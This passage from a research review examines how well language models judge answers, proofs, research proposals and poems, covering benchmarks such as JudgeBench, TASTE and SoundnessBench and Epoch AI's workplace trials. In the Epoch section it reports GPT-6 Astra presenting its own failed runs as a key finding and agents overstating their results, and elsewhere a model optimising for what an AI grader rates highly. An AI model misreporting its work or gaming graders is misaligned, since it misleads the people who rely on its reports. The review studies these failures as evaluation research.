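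A newer release may also have improved at something other than judging. MiniMax, for instance, focused on agentic work when training its series. For a decision model, answering and judging both mean picking an option, so its scores on the two kinds of test should be closely related, whereas writing a proof and marking one have less in common.

Lin and colleagues found that models that answered questions more accurately were generally better judges too, but the link was weaker on individual questions. There, whether the answer being judged was right mattered more than whether the judge could have answered the question itself. All 11 judges were too lenient. The share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. This excess barely changed with size among Google's Gemma 3 models, at 17 points for the 4-billion-weight version, 16 for the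 12-billion version and 17 for the 27-billion version.

Reasoning can improve a model's judgments more than an upgrade does. Subramanian also tested ordinary language models on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with one right answer each. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3.5-4B improved from 65.6% to 84.0%, and GPT-5.6 improved from 84.4% to 93.1%. The small model's gain was about as large as the difference between the best and worst decision models. When reasoning, that model took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with less than a second for a decision model of similar size.

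Most of the decision models did as well as the reasoning judges when given a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, with 11 of the 14 scoring between 90.3% and 93.4%. They had mainly lacked a way to work out the right answer. This also fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that more reasoning didn't help with facts, since a model can't work out the score of an old basketball game the way it can work out a sum.

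### Confidence across model sizes

A model that answers badly could still be useful if it could identify its wrong answers. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested this with five models and three sets of questions. It compared nine confidence measures, including P(True), the probability a model gives when asked whether its answer is right.

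They measured AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, although they describe the results as calibration. The table lists P(True) results on a broad academic test (MMLU) and on medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), largest models first.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUROC | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 0.62 | 42% | 0.64 |
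| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 0.51 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38% | 0.67 | 19% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 35% | 0.67 | 20% | 0.65 |

Accuracy falls by more than a third from the top of the table to the bottom, but the AUROC doesn't. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can assess their own answers about as reliably as large ones. That seems right for these models, although none of them assessed their answers well. An AUROC of 0.67 is closer to guessing than to a perfect score, and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as guessing.

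The results don't show that small models judge as well as large ones, because each model assessed its own answers. A better judge could get the same score if its errors were harder to spot.

Another weakness of their main comparison is that it uses whichever of the nine methods worked best for each model and set of questions. In 6 of the 15 cases, the best method used only the probability of the words in the answer, without asking the model to judge it.

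Calibration in the stricter sense, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, doesn't reliably improve with ability either. Subramanian found that Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning was the most accurate judge on JudgeBench (94.7%), but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 8.7 points. The average difference was 5.6 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, which was much less accurate (70.1%), and 1.9 points for Jev.

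### Models trained to grade

A new release may judge better than the last one because its developer trained it to grade. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and used its grades as rewards when training a proof-writing model, DeepSeekMath-V2. It also rewarded that model for assessing its own proofs accurately. The ability of such a model to evaluate its own work therefore comes partly from direct training, not just from learning to write proofs.

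Kong and colleagues tested this kind of training on Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a fairly weak proof writer, using about 2,000 proofs that experts had marked. They rewarded the model both for reaching the right verdict and for explaining the errors as the experts had. At first this made the model too strict. It rejected 80% of invalid proofs, up from 52%, but accepted only 57% of valid ones, down from 76%. After they added about 1,200 correct proofs to the training data, most of them made by having models repair faulty ones, it accepted 81% of valid proofs.

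| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before training | 76% | 52% |
| After training | 81% | 77% |
| After training, eight verdicts that must all accept | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 63% | 80% |

A weak writer thus became a better judge than the strongest writer in the study. Requiring eight acceptances also helped. Extra votes had done little in other experiments, which used majority voting, but here one rejection is enough to catch an error.

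The test used only 94 proofs. The proofs were new to the trained model, but it had probably seen other proofs of the same problems, which GPT-5.5 had not. Kong and colleagues also don't report whether the trained model became better at writing proofs, so the result doesn't show how far the ability to judge proofs can develop separately from the ability to write them.

Two judges of the same size can also differ in accuracy because of their training. Among Subramanian's decision models, pplx-flash and Kev-4B each have about 4 billion weights and come from the same family of base models. Given the same checklist of questions about each response, pplx-flash scored 72.3% on JudgeBench and Kev-4B 68.3%. Subramanian attributes the difference to the training recipe.

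Song and colleagues avoided this problem by using only base models, which developers have not yet trained to chat or follow instructions. Their comparison of sizes is therefore cleaner than any comparison of commercial releases. It is also less relevant to anyone choosing between commercial models, because those have had the later training and their developers rarely disclose how much of it involved grading.

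## Comparisons with expert judgement, and observation of models at real work

The only standard for a research proposal, a graphic or a poem is the opinion of people who know the field, whereas maths proofs and basketball scores have right answers. Experts also disagree with each other, so a model that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Choosing between research proposals

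*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often models prefer the same research proposals as experienced researchers do. The proposals are about AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 first read 93 real proposals from an Anthropic fellowship programme and worked out questions that might have prompted them. Baig, Joren and Benton dropped weak questions and added some of their own, for a total of 45. Opus 4.6 then answered these questions with new proposals, which were the ones used in the comparison.

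The developers also had Opus 4.6 grade its own proposals. The model wrote 80 for each question, then picked the best over several rounds in further calls with separate grading instructions. An agent built on Opus 4.6 then helped to choose a varied set, and people checked its choices. This left three proposals per question. The benchmark contains only those three, so it can't be used to check whether the grading calls kept the right ones.

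Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, read the remaining 135 proposals. Four of them worked on each question. Each scored the question's three proposals from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Before discussion, the preferences matched 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but it raised agreement from 59% to 68% where the researchers were strongly confident. When the scores also differed by at least two points, agreement reached 83%, though on fewer than 20 pairs of proposals.

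Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which talking can fix. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. In those cases it's less clear that either person was wrong.

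The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. For each pair, one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who hadn't talked to the first one. These scores favoured the same proposal as the first researcher's 77% of the time. The scores for the two proposals often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The filters used only the first researcher's scores, so the others were free to disagree.

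### What the models' scores mean

Nineteen models judged the pairs at their highest reasoning settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The rest scored within the range expected from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agentic work.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If 19 judges guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's overall score is therefore poor evidence that it can judge proposals at all.

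Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is harder to attribute to chance than its overall 60%. The two figures imply that it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing.

A likely reason is that the models applied the wrong standard. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that criterion 42% of the time, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Removing the question from the prompt, which doesn't require a better model, raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points.

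Fable 5 also improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. Longer reasoning produced the same 12-point gain when the model scored each proposal separately, and no other model gained in both formats. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, and the models most affected by order tended to agree least with the researchers.

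Opus 4.6 was one of the 19 judges, so it was evaluating its own text in a fresh call. It did no better than guessing. Opus 4.6 had written both proposals in every pair, so self-preference can't explain the result. Its earlier grading may partly explain it. If a model discards the drafts whose faults it can see, the remaining drafts will differ mostly in ways it can't see. Other models share many of its mistakes, so this filtering could have made the test harder for them too.

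The 77% is not a score for people who are always right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 77% when $q$ is about 87%. On the same assumptions, a judge who always picked the better proposal would match the benchmark only 87% of the time, and Fable 5's 60% would mean that it picked the better one about 64% of the time. Noise in the labels therefore doesn't explain the gap between models and people. It makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

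A better objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, which is ten minutes per proposal. The models used at most a few thousand tokens on a typical comparison. Both limits allow a first impression, but not a check of whether a plan repeats earlier work or would run within its budget.

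The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers talked to a colleague before finalising their scores, while the models judged alone. TASTE shows that a model working alone matches a confident researcher's choice less often than researchers do after a discussion. It doesn't show that a model has worse judgement than a researcher working alone, since the researchers' scores before the discussion hardly agreed with each other.

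Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, leads TasteVal, another benchmark, which tests "experimental research taste". Mowshowitz suspects that TasteVal mostly measures skill at designing experiments, and that some of its material may have leaked. Even a sound score wouldn't show that Astra can choose between proposals, because a model may be able to design a test of an idea without being able to judge whether the idea is worth testing. Mowshowitz also finds Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If that finding is right, a model's approval is weaker evidence of quality for Astra's work than for other work.

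### Spotting a flawed research plan

Judging whether a plan could work at all should be easier than choosing between two reasonable proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first kind of judgement with plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score the soundness of each paper's methods. From 35,209 submissions, the researchers kept papers whose reviewers were confident and largely agreed, and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 strong papers and 458 weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper and left out the results.

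Twelve models judged the plans under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for an assessment, and the strict one told the model to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong. The last column gives $d'$, a measure of how well a judge separates good plans from bad ones, calculated here from the standard-prompt results.

| Judge | Strong plans accepted, standard | Weak plans rejected, standard | Strong plans accepted, strict | Weak plans rejected, strict | $d'$, standard |
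| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 2% | 76% | 39% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 6% | 25% | 87% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 26% | 36% | 89% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 28% | 66% | 72% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 65% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Average of all 12 models | 92% | 26% | 36% | 80% | |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the weak plans on average. People wrote the original papers, so self-preference can't explain this leniency.

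The strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling strong plans from weak ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. Opus 4.6 did best, but its $d'$ still fell from 1.3 to about 1.0. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's judges had instead become more lenient, also without becoming more discerning.

Newer releases rejected more weak plans, but this too was partly because they were stricter. GPT-5.4 rejected the most under the standard prompt, yet it separated strong plans from weak ones slightly less well than Opus 4.6, as measured by $d'$. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 26% of the weak plans, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also accepted fewer strong plans, so both had a $d'$ of about 1.1. A developer who counted only the rejected weak plans would think that Gemini's judgement had clearly improved.

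The labels are imperfect because ICLR's reviewers had read the whole paper. They may have marked down a good plan because it was carried out badly, which no judge could see from the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that the researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each plan, and single opinions agreed poorly in TASTE.

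Opus 4.6 did much better here than on TASTE. If one plan is strong and the other weak, a judge with a given $d'$ should prefer the strong one with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. For a $d'$ of 1.3 this is about 83%, whereas on TASTE the same model was close to 50%. The plans in SoundnessBench came from opposite ends of a large pool of human work. The proposals in TASTE came from one writer and had already passed its own filter. The two tests also asked different things, because a plan can have sound methods and still not be worth carrying out.

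A model's own drafts of the same piece of work are usually more like the proposals in TASTE, so 83% is probably too high an estimate for a developer who wants a model to pick the best of several competent drafts.

### Models doing a research organisation's work

Benchmarks give the judge a finished text to evaluate, but at work a model has to notice by itself that something it did needs another look. *How close is AI to taking my job*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, argues for regularly giving models tasks that people already do at work and having people judge the results. One of Epoch AI's researchers tried this with several parts of their job, and the AI failed all of them.

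In October 2026 Epoch ran a larger version (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no help from people.

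Epoch graded the models' work against the standards it applies to its own staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Meeting all of them would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needs judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after it was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

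Poor self-evaluation can lead a model to report a false finding. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read only the report would have been misled, and even a judge might have missed the mistake without seeing the experiment's settings, where the evidence was.

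The example doesn't show why Astra missed the problem. It may have misunderstood the empty answers or never looked at them. Asking the same model in a fresh call why so many runs returned nothing could help to distinguish these explanations. If it gave the right reason, it had the knowledge but hadn't used it, like GPT-4 when it rejected its own false claims about prime numbers.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer releases. None met Epoch's standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of general capability. Those two roughly tie on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

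That preference matters more in practice than a bias between two models. A judge that rates a first draft above a professional's gives no reason to revise it, and would wrongly advise a manager deciding whether to keep the human version.

The cause may be a general preference for model-written text rather than each model's preference for its own. In the data that Żatuchin analysed, models strongly preferred model-written descriptions to human ones, but showed no clear extra preference for their own. Epoch's models might have chosen another model's report over the human one just as readily. The result would be the same for a manager, but using a judge model from another company would help against self-preference and do little against a preference that all the models share.

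Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a task where the quality of the work could be measured. Epoch asked agents to invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An inflated claim of this kind is easy to expose because anyone can rerun the measurement, but there is no such check on a claim to have found the most interesting result in a dataset.

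A field study like Epoch's can reveal failures that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, such as a badly chosen setting, but it measures failure rates much less precisely. Eleven tasks with one attempt each can't show whether GPT-6 Astra misreads its own experiments often or did so once. The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it is reasonable for tracking what models still can't do, but it makes the average score lower than it would be across all of Epoch's work.

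### A poem, its critic and three rewrites

In March 2026 the essayist Gwern, who has long experimented with AI poetry, discussed a poem by K. A. Hays with GPT-5.4 Pro. The exchange, published in full in *Human Perception at a Red Light* (Gwern, 2026), resembles Jang's original test, but with a model three years newer and a more demanding reader. In the poem, a driver waiting at a red light watches a child play a street piano and thinks about machines that can drive and kill.

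GPT-5.4 Pro replied that the poem relied almost entirely on its idea, and that the language only conveyed it. It criticised the arbitrary line breaks, the lack of much sound patterning and the unprepared final turn. It suggested a loose rhythm, line breaks that delay key words, and about a fifth less abstraction. A poet could use these specific criticisms. But Gwern had already told the model that the poem was weak, so the reply doesn't show that it would have reached that verdict unprompted.

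Gwern then challenged the model to do better by sketching ten rewrites, revising each one repeatedly, giving them star ratings and printing the best three. These were a sonnet, a version with strong alliteration, and a "split-screen" poem that alternates a machine's log entries with a human voice. Gwern could judge only these three, so nobody knows whether the model had rated a better one too low to print.

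Three other models criticised the drafts, and GPT-5.4 Pro used their comments in a final revision. It accepted, for example, that the poems had gained form but lost the original's interruptions. All three final versions restored the child's shout about finishing the song, which every first draft had left out. So the model could recognise a sound criticism from another model and act on it.

The repair introduced a new awkward phrase into the sonnet. The child now "shouts in bold", which keeps a rhyme with "gold". GPT-5.4 Pro still rated the sonnet about equal to the split-screen version as a standalone poem, though it preferred the split-screen version as a reply to Hays. Gwern thought the split-screen poem was clearly the best and the sonnet was routine, with too tidy an ending. The model probably ranked the poems in the conversation where it had written them, which is the setting where Khullar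 and colleagues found inflated ratings. But nobody asked for the ranking again in a fresh call, so the disagreement could equally come from a difference in taste.

Gwern found that the revisions improved the poems and preferred the final split-screen version to Hays's original, but called the results "good, but not memorable". The criticism improved the poems' execution but added no new ideas. The split-screen poem, for example, kept the original's path from red light to departure. The most visible addition was a grackle in place of a sparrow, a more interesting bird that served the same purpose.

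This limit may come from the procedure as much as from the model. A critic asked to improve a draft will mostly look at the lines already there. One of the other models, Kimi K2.5 Thinking, wrote the same thing and proposed ending the split-screen poem with the driver's reply cut off after "I". Gwern thought this much better than GPT-5.4 Pro's ending. Kimi was responding to an argument by Gwern, so a person had again directed the model to the weakness.

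One poem and one reader can't establish how often a model misranks its own work. Gwern also knew which model had written what, and had argued before that AI poetry needs a rich stock of ideas and allusions, which is what these poems turned out to lack. But because the case is reported in full, readers can follow each criticism into the next draft and disagree with Gwern about the result, whereas TASTE shows only whether a verdict matches a label.

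Gwern usually collects words, phrases and unrelated themes before the model starts writing, so that it has to choose among ideas that don't fit together easily. GPT-5.4 Pro recommended something similar after the final revision, though it had not proposed this when it set out to fix the poem. It wrote that the next improvement would come from "importing a foreign archive" rather than from tighter metre.
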